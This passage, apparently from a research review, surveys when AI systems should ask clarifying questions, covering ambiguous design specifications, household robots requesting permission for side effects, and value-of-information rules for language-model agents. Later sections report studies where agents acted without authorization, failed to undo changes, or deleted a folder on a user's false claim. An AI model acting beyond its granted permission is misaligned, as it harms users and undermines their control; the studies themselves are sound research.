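The example also shows that a question is sometimes needed. Suppose 0.2 and 0.5 are the only readings. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the design steadily worse under the first reading and steadily better under the second, and any x outside that range is worse under both readings than the nearer end. The best compromise is therefore the x at which the two losses are equal. That x is about 0.36, and the loss there is about 59% under either reading. No design comes close to the 5% tolerance, so the designer has to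 ask.

### The test on 36 published problems

To build a test set, Yang and Wang collected preprints on topology optimization and screened the main examples in them. Of the 132 examples their software could handle, 57 were still ambiguous given the text and figures. They call these counts estimates because spot checks found errors in the screening. They dropped the examples they could not reconstruct and resolved a few others, which left 36 problems with 134 readings in all. They then treated each reading in turn as the intended one and simulated exact answers to every question instead of asking engineers.

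In 26 of the 36 problems, using the default reading instead of asking led to a design that failed under at least one other reading. The default is usually the reading the source appears to show.

| Rule | Questions | Accepted designs that failed under the intended reading (of 134) | Reference designs computed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the default reading | 0 | 65 | 1.0 |
| Ask about every open detail | 188 | 0 | 1.0 |
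| Ask only about certain types of detail | 143 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Check only the default design, and ask if it fails | 117 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Full method | 105 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Full method, computing references only when needed | 105 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Try a compromise design first, then the full method | 75 | 0 | 6.8 |

The full method asked 83 fewer questions than asking about everything. Most of this reduction came from the acceptance test. The simpler rule in the fourth row, which uses the same test, avoided 71 of the 83 questions. It checks only one design, the default given the answers so far, and asks about missing details in a fixed order. Letting the software choose among all the computed designs avoided the other 12.

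Choosing the order of the questions by worst-case loss saved no questions, since a fixed order with the same test and designs also led to 105. However, only 11 of the 36 problems had two optional details to ask about, and the rest had at most one, so the order could hardly have mattered. Yang and Wang also tried a larger set of 41 problems and 240 readings, in which more details were open. On that set, the full method asked fewer questions than either of two fixed orders and accepted designs more often. It could still ask more than the best fixed order for a given problem, but that order is known only in hindsight.

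The full method asked 136 questions at a tolerance of 1%, 105 at 5%, and 92 at 20%. The tolerance mattered less than one might expect because most losses were either tiny or very large. In the two-dimensional problems, the default design never had a worst-case loss between 5% and 1,000%. In many of the problems where the default design failed, it had almost no material where another reading placed the load. Some failures depended on how Yang and Wang had reconstructed the problems, but the default design still failed in 20 problems after they added solid material around all the possible load points and removed readings in which a load or support acted at a single point.

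Preferences are usually more gradual than this. With Plans X and Y, the loss rises steadily as the weight moves away from the switch point, so a modest change in the tolerance can determine whether to ask. The test on engineering problems is good evidence that many missing details do not affect the decision. It is weaker evidence about close calls, which are common when people weigh one benefit against another.

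Avoiding questions also takes computation. Even the less computationally demanding version of the method computed about 4.6 extra reference designs for each question it avoided. That took nearly three minutes in two-dimensional problems and 39 minutes in three-dimensional ones, not counting the time spent trying designs under other readings. An engineer at the next desk could answer sooner, and Yang and Wang recommend asking every question when answers are easy to get and immediate. They expect the method to be more useful when replies are slow or require a specialist, but they did not test it with real people. If nobody can answer, the check can still find a design that is good enough under every reading.

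### Questions that only seem necessary

Even when every computed design fails, a question may be unnecessary, because the software may not have computed a design that suits every reading. Yang and Wang give an example with two readings, both with a reference of 1. One design has compliances of 1 and 10 under the two readings, and another has 10 and 1. Each has a worst-case loss of 9, or 900%, so the software would ask which reading is right. A third design has a compliance of 1 under both readings, but if the software never computes that design, it will ask an unnecessary question.

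The last row of the table suggests that this happened often. There, the software first tried to optimize one design for all the readings, and asked questions only if that design failed. This reduced the total from 105 questions to 75, so at least 30 of the full method's questions were unnecessary. A better way of finding the compromise design saved two more. We can't tell how many of the remaining 73 were needed, because these searches can also miss a design that works.

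This problem doesn't arise with a short, complete list of options. If X and Y are the only plans and the tolerance is 0.05, we can check both and show that neither is good enough for every open weight. But the proof applies only to that list. If the travel agent found another plan that scored 0.85 on speed and 0.6 on cheapness, it would be at most 0.05 worse than X or Y at any weight between 0.4 and 1, so the agent could book it without asking. It may be worth looking for a third plan before asking a client to choose between two imperfect ones.

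Proving that a series of questions is as short as possible is even harder. Shah and Yu can measure waste in elections because the candidates are fixed. Even then, a sensible order can waste many questions. In a Borda count, candidates earn more points the higher each voter ranks them. Suppose an organizer asks all voters for their first choice, then all of them for their second, and so on until the winner is certain. With 21 candidates, this can take about ten times as many questions as necessary, because a single voter who ranks the two front-runners last can prolong the questioning for everyone. One remedy is to stop asking voters who have already ranked all the candidates who could still win.

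A system that looks only one question ahead can also miss useful combinations of questions. Suppose two details are missing, each with two possible values, and the best design for each of the four readings fails badly under the other three. Neither answer alone would lower the worst-case loss, but the two together would bring it to zero. The procedure in *UCP-Networks* would stop here because neither question seems worth asking, a limitation noted in the paper. Yang and Wang's method would continue and find the right design, but it would choose the first question alphabetically. It also asks at most three optional questions. In the larger set of problems, this limit left it without an acceptable design in 8 of 240 cases, all with four open details.

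A person willing to answer may also want to know how many questions to expect. Boutilier and colleagues analyze a strategy that always asks about the least certain number in the model and halves its range. They prove that if the model has n unknown numbers, every n questions at least halve an upper bound on the regret. Their car-rental model has 435 unknown numbers, so reducing the bound to an eighth could take 1,305 questions. Another strategy asks only about numbers that affect the current recommendation or the option that could beat it by the most. It worked much better in their experiments, but its theoretical guarantees are weaker.

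### What the acceptance test leaves out

Some details need an answer even though they make no difference to the regret. Reversing a single load changes the direction in which the structure bends but not the compliance or the best design, so the acceptance test would never lead to a question about the load's direction along its line. Yang and Wang always ask anyway, because an engineer who later calculates displacements or stresses will need to know. They also always ask about an unstated load angle or material budget, though they say the test could have handled these. The totals above exclude these mandatory questions.

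Whether a question is needed therefore depends on which decisions its answer will affect. The direction of the load does not affect the choice of design, but it may affect the next calculation. The method does not limit which decisions an answer can affect or how much of the design it can change. An answer about the height of a load can alter the whole layout. This is reasonable for a fact, since an engineer wants the true load to apply throughout the project. It is harder to justify for a preference that someone stated while considering one particular choice.

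The check also covers only the listed readings. A design can pass under all of them and fail badly if the load is just outside the listed range. Deciding which readings to include is a matter of judgment. AI agents drafted the problems, and Yang and Wang reviewed them independently. One kept all 69 optional details open, while the other kept only 44. The main test uses mostly values that both accepted, while the larger set includes every value that either accepted. In the larger set, the full method asked an average of 1.4 questions per case, as many as asking about everything took in the main test, so the choice of readings affected the number of questions about as much as the method did.

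Whatever the list, the software treats each answer as correct, so a design can pass just as easily when a question's wording has led the person to the wrong answer. Yang and Wang suggest that an interface could show people the readings still open, the candidate designs and the reason for each question, but they have not tested one.

The references are also imperfect, because each is only the best design the software has found. If a better one exists, the true loss is larger than the calculated one. When Yang and Wang searched harder, the loss in three accepted cases rose just above the tolerance, to about 5.1%. Finer simulations had larger effects, raising the worst-case loss of the best design in one problem from 1.1% to 13.3%. They changed decisions in three of the nine problems Yang and Wang had selected for closer checks, but in none of the 21 other two-dimensional problems.

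Asking about everything does not avoid this weakness. At a tolerance of 2%, even that rule accepted one design that failed. The answers had settled which reading was right, but a design the software had made for a different reading performed better.

To get a firmer guarantee, Yang and Wang replaced each reference with a compliance that no design could beat. The software could then accept a design in only 37 of the 134 cases, even with no limit on questions. Guarantees can be hard to get for preferences too. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's simulations, 28% to 70% of runs met the stopping rule, depending on the setting, and the rest ran out of questions first.

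## A household robot that asks which side effects are allowed

In Yang and Wang's method, one answer can change an entire design. A robot in someone's home needs a tighter limit because it can spoil things the person never thought to mention. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) proposed such a limit in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their robot may change only what the person has explicitly permitted, but it can ask for a few more permissions if they might lead to a better plan.

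In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The person mentioned only the switch, so the robot can't tell which of these side effects they would mind.

### Free, locked and unknown

The robot describes the house as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. A feature is free if the robot knows it may change that feature, locked if it knows it must not, and unknown otherwise. The robot's own location and the switch are free because the task implies that they will change. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise.

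Its default is the best plan that leaves every locked and unknown feature unchanged. The 2018 method assumes that such a plan exists and asks for permissions only to improve on it. Suppose the robot has these plans, with times invented for illustration:

| Plan | Features changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Move box 1 and open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 | 14 |
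| Move box 2 and open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 16 |
| Walk around the boxes and open door 2 | Door 2 | 20 |
| Take the long way round | None | 30 |

The default is the long way round. The house also has a third box and a third door, but the robot would not change them even if it could, so it has no reason to ask about them. To find the features that matter, the software first plans as if everything were allowed, which gives the route across the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and repeats this for each feature that comes up. Four features matter, with 16 possible combinations of locked and free. The software needs to solve only five planning problems because it can skip the others, which would give plans it has already found.

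### Choosing which permissions to request

The robot may interrupt the person once and ask about a fixed number of features, say two. It chooses the pair with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret here is the time the robot could lose by asking about one pair instead of another. *UCP-Networks* applied worst-case regret to single decisions, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applied it to sequences of actions.

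| Features in the question | Worst case | Regret (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | The person would allow box 1 and door 2, but not the carpet | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Carpet and either box | The person would allow box 1 and door 2, but not the carpet | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Any pair without the carpet | The person would allow only the carpet | 30 − 10 = 20 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and door 2.

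This measure compares a question only with others of the same size, which can make the question look better than it is. If the robot can ask about only one feature, the carpet is the best choice, with a worst-case regret of 10 seconds. But if the person would forbid the carpet and allow box 1 and door 2, the robot would take 30 seconds when 14 were possible, a loss of 16. The measure does not count 6 of those seconds because no question about a single feature could have made the 14-second plan available.

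The method also doesn't account for how much delay a person will tolerate. Someone who doesn't mind waiting 20 extra seconds needs no question, since the default never loses more time than that. Someone who tolerates only 6 seconds needs a question, but perhaps only the one about the carpet, because a "yes" would already give the robot its fastest plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot asking one question at a time could use earlier answers to decide what to ask next, for instance asking about the boxes only after learning that it may open door 2. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which describes a benchmark for language-model agents, likewise makes the regret of not asking about a hidden fact depend on what else the agent knows.

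Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets in random places. The robot usually incurred a penalty for crossing bare floor but none for crossing carpet, so it could often do better with permission to cross carpets. The method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. A greedy method often did as well for small questions but did worse as the questions got larger. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered.

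Slides by Zhang and colleagues show how the greedy method can fail. The robot asks for the two permissions that the fastest plan needs, a choice with a worst-case regret of 10. Replacing one of them with a permission for a different plan reduces the regret to 1.

### When no plan is known to be safe

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop the assumption that the robot starts with a safe plan. If every route changes something the robot doesn't know it may change, it could avoid side effects by standing still, but then the switch would stay on. Instead, it asks about one feature at a time until it either has a plan the person permits or can show that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, given an estimate of how likely the person is to allow each change.

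Suppose the carpet is now off-limits, and the only remaining plans are to open door 2 and move either box 1 or box 2. The person has a 50% chance of allowing the door and a 60% chance of allowing each box. Asking about the door first takes an average of 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 when the robot starts with a box. Although the person is more likely to allow a box, both plans need the door, so a "no" about the door would end the questioning.

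To find such questions, Zhang and colleagues use irreducible infeasible sets, a concept from mathematical optimization. Each set is a group of prohibitions that blocks every plan even if everything else is allowed, but lifting any one of them would leave some plan open. In the example, door 2 is one set and the two boxes together are the other. The robot has a safe plan once the person has allowed at least one feature in every set. Safe plans are ruled out if every plan involves at least one feature the person has forbidden.

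The robot can treat these as two checklists. A "yes" ticks off blocking sets, a "no" ticks off plans, and the robot stops when either list is complete. The simpler of the two rules in the paper scores a feature by the share of each list it would tick off, multiplied by the chance of the answer that would do so:

- Door 2 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75.
- Each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

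Choosing the highest score at each step works well because both lists have a property called adaptive submodularity, which means diminishing returns when each choice can depend on what earlier ones revealed. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, illustrate it with sensors that are installed one at a time and may fail. A new sensor adds more coverage when few others are working. Similarly, asking about a feature now will, on average, tick off at least as many items as asking about it later. They prove that for problems of this kind, always taking the step with the largest expected gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected result for a fixed number of steps.

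The robot doesn't get this guarantee, because it can't know in advance which list it will complete, and the simpler rule can pick questions that work toward the wrong one. If the person has a 90% chance of allowing the door and a 10% chance of allowing each box, the rule still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. But a safe plan exists only about 17% of the time, so it is better to ask about the boxes first, which will probably rule out both plans. The second rule, which estimates how many questions remain, starts with the boxes and needs 2.09 questions on average.

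In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, calculating the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, and the two rules were much faster. Results were similar in a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to work out its lists. Simpler rules did well mainly when the person was likely to allow almost everything or almost nothing.

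These questions are easier to justify than those in the 2018 paper, because the robot can't do its job without an answer. But the method accepts any safe plan, no matter how slow. It also counts every permission as one question, whether it's for opening a door or ruining a carpet.

### What a "yes" allows

If the person doesn't reply in the 2018 example, the robot takes the long way round and loses at most 20 seconds. In the 2020 version, the robot leaves the switch on if it gets no reply, which is harmless for a lamp but might not be for an oven. In both, a "yes" about door 2 gives the robot permission to change only door 2.

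The limit holds partly because Zhang and colleagues assume that answers are independent, so permission to move box 1 implies nothing about box 2. They made this assumption for simplicity and suggest relaxing it when features are known to go together. If all boxes had the same status, the robot could ask about just one. This would save questions, but each answer would apply to boxes the person may not have considered.

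The permission also doesn't limit how the robot may change the feature. Once door 2 is free, the robot may leave it open, even if the person assumed it would close the door before the cat got out. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues also consider "revertible" features, which the robot may change if it restores them by the end. In their example, this narrower permission adds only one step, closing the door. Language-model agents often fail to plan for restoring what they change. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of ten models on requests that implied a temporary change, such as reducing on-screen motion for a video-editing session. In 64% of cases, the agents made no plan to undo the change.

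People attach other conditions too. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024), one person wanted a robot to water the plants on weekdays but only remind them to do it at weekends. Another was happy for it to put away pots and pans as long as it made no noise while they were asleep. A yes-or-no answer would leave out these conditions.

### What the permission gains

A question about the carpet alone also leaves out what the person would get in return. In the example, crossing the carpet saves 20 seconds compared with the long way round. That saving falls to 10 seconds if the robot may also open door 2, and to 4 seconds if it may move box 1 as well.

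Suppose someone would accept a dirty carpet to save more than 15 seconds, and doesn't mind the robot opening door 2. They say "yes" to both, because crossing the carpet would save 20 seconds. The robot then crosses the carpet, because its model doesn't penalize changing a free feature. This is only 10 seconds faster than going through door 2, and keeping the carpet clean was worth 15 seconds to them. Their truthful "yes" to the carpet left them worse off than a "no" would have.

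The robot could avoid this by asking about the door first, and then asking whether finishing 10 seconds sooner is worth a dirty carpet. The second question is a trade-off question with a switch point, whereas "free" and "locked" describe the carpet without regard to the time saved.

Later research has paid more attention to such trade-offs. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar classify the 2018 method as one for side effects that are certain, irreversible and avoidable. They argue that when a robot can't avoid side effects, it needs to know how much of them the person will tolerate for the sake of the task. They also warn that the robot and the person may describe the world differently, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume in both papers that the descriptions match.

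Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, replace permissions with graded penalties. Their robot learns from feedback whether a side effect is absent, mild or severe, and adds a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. In one simulation, each step adds a penalty of 1, so avoiding a severe side effect justifies a detour of up to ten steps. The researchers set this trade-off themselves, and the feedback covers only how bad a side effect is, not how long a detour it justifies. The robot assumes that every action is harmless until it learns otherwise, so without feedback it carries on. This is the reverse of the default Zhang and colleagues chose. Anand and Saisubramanian used simulated or previously recorded feedback and left user studies for future work.

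### Why a preference is not a permission

A robot may have good evidence that someone wouldn't mind a side effect without having permission to cause it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence from permission in a framework for agents that offer help without being asked. The agent's beliefs about what the user wants change with everything the user does. A separate ledger records which objects, purposes and actions the user has authorized, and when that authorization expires. Only a verified consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter the ledger. When authorization is unknown, the agent may ask for it but may not act.

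Suppose the robot has watched someone cross the carpet in muddy boots for a month and is 95% sure that this person doesn't care about the carpet. It can use this belief to decide what to ask first, as the robot in the 2020 paper does, but it still needs permission to cross the carpet. Tang and colleagues make authorization a strict limit because a large enough benefit could outweigh a penalty.

Behavior is also ambiguous evidence of consent. In a household simulation described in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a robot moves a laptop to the sofa, and a language model playing the resident decides how to respond. The model is told to minimize effort, so it may leave the laptop there because putting it back would be a nuisance. If the robot took this as approval, it would learn to move things whenever people couldn't be bothered to stop it.

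People may also permit something they would rather avoid. With separate records, the robot could have permission to cross the carpet and still estimate that the person would accept a 15-second delay to keep it clean. It would then go through door 2 if it could, and cross the carpet only if the alternative was the long way round. The 2018 model can't represent this preference, because it assigns no penalty to anything the person permits.

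Tang and colleagues propose this structure in a survey and do not test it, but some software already has similar rules. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can by default edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. The criteria in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reject two common excuses for acting without permission: that the user approved similar work earlier, and that the agent asked for approval afterwards. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses the need to recheck an old permission because the agent itself may have changed, for instance by gaining new tools.

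Being able to undo an action doesn't remove the need for permission. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept acting first only if the agent tells the user about any doubt while the action can still be undone. Making actions reversible led the more cautious of 13 older models to act more often. Of the 12 models that acted despite signs that the request was ambiguous, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those cases.

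Even explicit permission can rest on a mistake. In another of their tests, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. On tasks like this, 27 older models went ahead in 28% of cases, compared with 67% when the user hadn't said the folder was empty. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on a false claim. The older models did better when they knew what the user was assuming, because they could check it against the record. A robot that asks to open door 2 could likewise find out whether the person assumes it will close the door again.

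## Language-model agents that weigh a question against the user's effort

The household robot of 2018 asks about a fixed number of features, even if the answer would save too little time to be worth an interruption. Researchers have built language-model assistants that try to estimate how much a question would improve the decision, subtract the effort of answering, and ask only if the result is positive.

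### What a question is worth

The calculation comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. Let V be the expected value of the best action, given what the system currently believes. For each possible answer, the system works out what V would be after hearing it, and then averages the results by how likely each answer is:

net value of a question = average V after the answer − V now − cost of asking

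Take Plans X and Y again, and suppose that every weight on speed between 0.4 and 1 is equally likely. On average, X is worth 0.69 and Y is worth 0.56, so a system that acts now takes X and expects 0.69. It could ask either of two questions first:

| Question | Answer | Chance | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X or Y?" | X | 74% | X | 0.744 |
| "X or Y?" | Y | 26% | Y | 0.604 |
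| "Is your weight on speed above 0.8?" | Yes | 33% | X | 0.83 |
| "Is your weight on speed above 0.8?" | No | 67% | X | 0.62 |

The first question raises the average from 0.69 to 0.708, a gain of about 0.018 before subtracting the person's effort in answering. The second leaves the average at 0.69, because the system would take X whatever the person said. But by the standard measure of information, the second question reveals slightly more about the person, 0.92 bits compared with 0.83. A system that chose questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty would therefore ask the second one.

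*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result. Leaving aside the effort involved, asking a question can't lower the expected value for a system that updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. If the system would take the same action after every answer, the gain is zero.

The value of a question also depends on how many choices its answer applies to. If asking carries a penalty of 0.02, "X or Y?" is not worth asking for a single trip. If the client will face the same choice ten times, the system remembers the answer, and the client's preference stays the same, the question is worth about 0.18, well above the penalty.

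### Stopping when the next question isn't worth it

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into agents that run on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each turn, the agent goes through four steps:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had heard that answer.
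4. The software calculates the net value of each question. The agent asks the best one if its value is positive, and otherwise acts.

The agent uses the model's probabilities and the utilities set by the task. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 is worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases is worth 10. The other two tasks are recommending a flight and shopping for a product, and in both the researchers removed details from the user's request.

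The flight task comes closest to a trade-off. The agent sees five earlier choices by the same user and has to predict which of three new flights, described by eight features, the user will prefer. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Rule | Average questions | Score before costs | Score if each question costs 0.01 | Score if each question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
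| Always ask two questions | 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Expected value, with the cost set to 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Expected value, with the cost set to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The expected-value rule did as well as four fixed questions while asking fewer than half as many. But in the last column, where the true penalty per question was 0.05, the agent given that figure scored 0.25, lower than the 0.28 scored by the agent given 0.01. The agent with the correct figure stopped asking too early, so it must have underestimated how much its questions would help.

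A confidence threshold can't account for the stakes. In one pair of examples, a 90% threshold would have kept the animal-guessing game going for 17 questions, although the expected-value agent had the right animal after eight. In the medical diagnosis task, the threshold would have ended the questions after the ninth, with the wrong disease. The expected-value agent continued to a thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis.

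Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables show a few more exceptions, most of them small. The most telling is in the guessing games with Gemini at a penalty of 0.20 per question, where asking nothing scored 0 and the expected-value rule scored −0.96. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that asks nothing, because it can always choose not to ask. This agent evidently overestimated the value of its questions.

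### Acting first and waiting for a correction

REVOIR, a method proposed by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, relies more on the language model. In their question-answering test, the model lists five things the user might have meant and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. It also grades its planned answer against each meaning, so it supplies both the probabilities and the utilities.

REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. A user asking who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. If the agent names the wrong actor and the user says which film they meant, the agent learns as much as it would have by asking. REVOIR therefore compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected.

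With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the highest limit on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when it had only one chance to answer. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. A variant that tried only to reduce uncertainty asked 9.1 questions without corrections and did slightly worse. Asking questions improved answer quality only a little, from 0.49 with no questions to 0.55 with 5.6.

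The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR had examples of other people's preferences to guess from. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asks, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

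Sometimes a broader action makes the question unnecessary. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. When given time to reason, it scored higher with such direct answers than with any of the questioning methods. The scoring didn't penalize length, so a user who wanted one name might rate the list lower. Still, the list served the same purpose as Yang and Wang's compromise designs, which suited every reading of a specification.

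### Who loses when the system guesses

An expected-value rule and a worst-case rule treat people with unusual preferences differently. Suppose a booking agent can choose a cheap plan with an overnight wait at a station or a more expensive plan without one. The cheap plan is worth 0.80 to 99 clients in 100, but 0.30 to the other client, who finds such nights unbearable. The expensive plan is worth 0.70 to everyone.

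Asking about the wait would gain 0.40 for one client in 100, or 0.004 on average. If asking a question subtracts 0.01, the agent books the cheap plan without asking, and the unusual client loses 0.40. The agent would ask only if at least 2.5% of clients shared that client's preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a preference that fewer than 1% of clients hold can never justify such a question, however serious the loss.

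The worst-case acceptance test does not use these percentages. With a tolerance of 0.05, neither plan passes, because the cheap one could lose 0.40 and the expensive one 0.10. The system therefore asks all 100 clients, which takes a total effort of 1.00 and spares one client a loss of 0.40. It would still ask them all if the designer had listed the preference as possible but none of them had it. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

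*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the same conflict between groups of users. Each person has several yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals may differ from their group on any preference. The system knows how common each taste is. It can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. Each question burdens the user as much as one correct guess benefits them.

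In the simplest case, everyone shares all of their group's preferences. Suppose there are six preferences and 90% of people belong to the larger group. If the system asks nothing and assumes everyone has the majority's preferences, the majority scores 6 and the minority scores 0, for an average of 5.4. One question would reveal the person's group, and everyone would score 5 after losing a point for the effort of answering. A system that maximizes the average therefore asks nothing. Compared with asking, each member of the majority gains one point and each member of the minority loses five. The question raises the average only if it settles more than ten preferences.

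Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and lowered the penalty per question to 0.3. Asking four questions gave the best average result, but worked better for people with common tastes. As the researchers gave more weight to people who fared badly, the best number of questions rose to nine, and then to all ten.

Prioritizing the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions, though. Asking about every kind of sushi still leaves everyone with 7 points out of 10, but questions carry a larger penalty in the theoretical model. Asking everything there would cancel the whole benefit, and a system that prioritizes only the worst-off does best to ask nothing.

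### Where the probabilities and costs come from

Park and colleagues' idealized system has the true frequency of each preference, but a real agent relies on a language model's estimates. Dong and colleagues compared how often the model's leading guess was right with the probability the model had assigned to it. The two matched reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases. This check can't show whether the model assigns the right probability to rare preferences, because they are rarely the leading guess. A preference that the model never lists gets no probability, so the rule gives the agent no reason to ask about it.

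The estimates can also describe the wrong thing. In the flight task, the prompts ask the model to estimate whether the user wants each feature lower, higher, or has no preference. Someone may want both a low price and few stops, and these estimates alone don't show how much they would pay to avoid a stop. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the user can resolve the first but may not reduce the second.

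The penalty for asking a question is also a guess. Someone has to choose between 0.01 and 0.05, even though Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold. The penalty is the same for the first question and the tenth, and for questions about an animal's neck and a patient's symptoms. At 0.05 per question, a correct diagnosis would offset the penalty for 200 questions. The researchers describe this as a first approximation and leave measuring real effort to later research with users.

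REVOIR penalizes words instead, and only above a limit. In the main question-answering test, questions of up to 100 words and replies of up to 50 words carry no penalty. Someone could spend ten minutes deciding whether a shorter journey is worth missing dinner with a friend, and REVOIR would count the one-word reply as no effort. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is more realistic because the assistant doesn't know how many questions the user will tolerate, and real users decide when to stop.

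Another weakness of the REVOIR tests is that a language model plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and showed little real uncertainty, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Real users may not know their preferences when the agent asks.

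Whether people really correct mistakes matters most for REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. If real users let such answers pass, acting first and relying on corrections is riskier than the simulations suggest. The study was small, and its participants judged someone else's conversation rather than an answer they needed themselves. In a separate test, simulated users sometimes replied "I don't remember exactly". This had little effect on REVOIR's results, but vague replies are a different problem from unnoticed errors.

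### When an answer comes too late

A question can also lose value while the agent works. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The paper assumes that the value of an answer shrinks as the share of completed steps that depended on the missing fact grows. If 60% of the steps depended on it, the answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

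To measure this, they removed information from task instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measures what an answer is worth at each point, regardless of whether the agent would have known to ask. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
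|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tasks with software tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input data, in tasks with software tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, in code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input data, in code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tasks with software tools, learning the goal helped a great deal 10% of the way through but little by 50%. Information about the input data lost its value more gradually. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in code repair even information at 90% helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between neighboring columns mean little.

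None of these tests involved a trade-off between two criteria, but the same reasoning should apply. A travel agent should ask how much a client would pay for a faster flight before booking the flight, because the hotel and everything after it depend on the arrival time. The agent can ask about the view from the hotel room later.

Gulati and colleagues also let three older models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this is much too late to ask about goals. But supplying the goal 10% of the way through the office tasks didn't help at all, so that conclusion depends on the results from the other tasks.

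## Heart transplant allocation: comparisons that shape many later decisions

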